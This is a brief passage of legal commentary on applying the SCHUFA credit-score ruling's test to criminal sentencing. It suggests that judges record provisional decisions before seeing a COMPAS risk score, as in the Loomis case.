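The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores is more realistic, because it treats a score as the decision itself if a third party relies heavily on that score. The ruling interprets the GDPR, which doesn't govern criminal courts, but a criminal court could adopt the same test.

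To apply it, the court would have to know when a score had changed a judge's mind. In Loomis's case, the only evidence was the judge's statement that COMPAS had made no difference, made after the sentence was challenged. Judges could instead write down a provisional decision before seeing the score. If the final decision is harsher, the defendant would know that the score may have mattered and could ask the court to explain it. Judges who expect to see a score might write less careful provisional decisions, so a court would have to check for that too.
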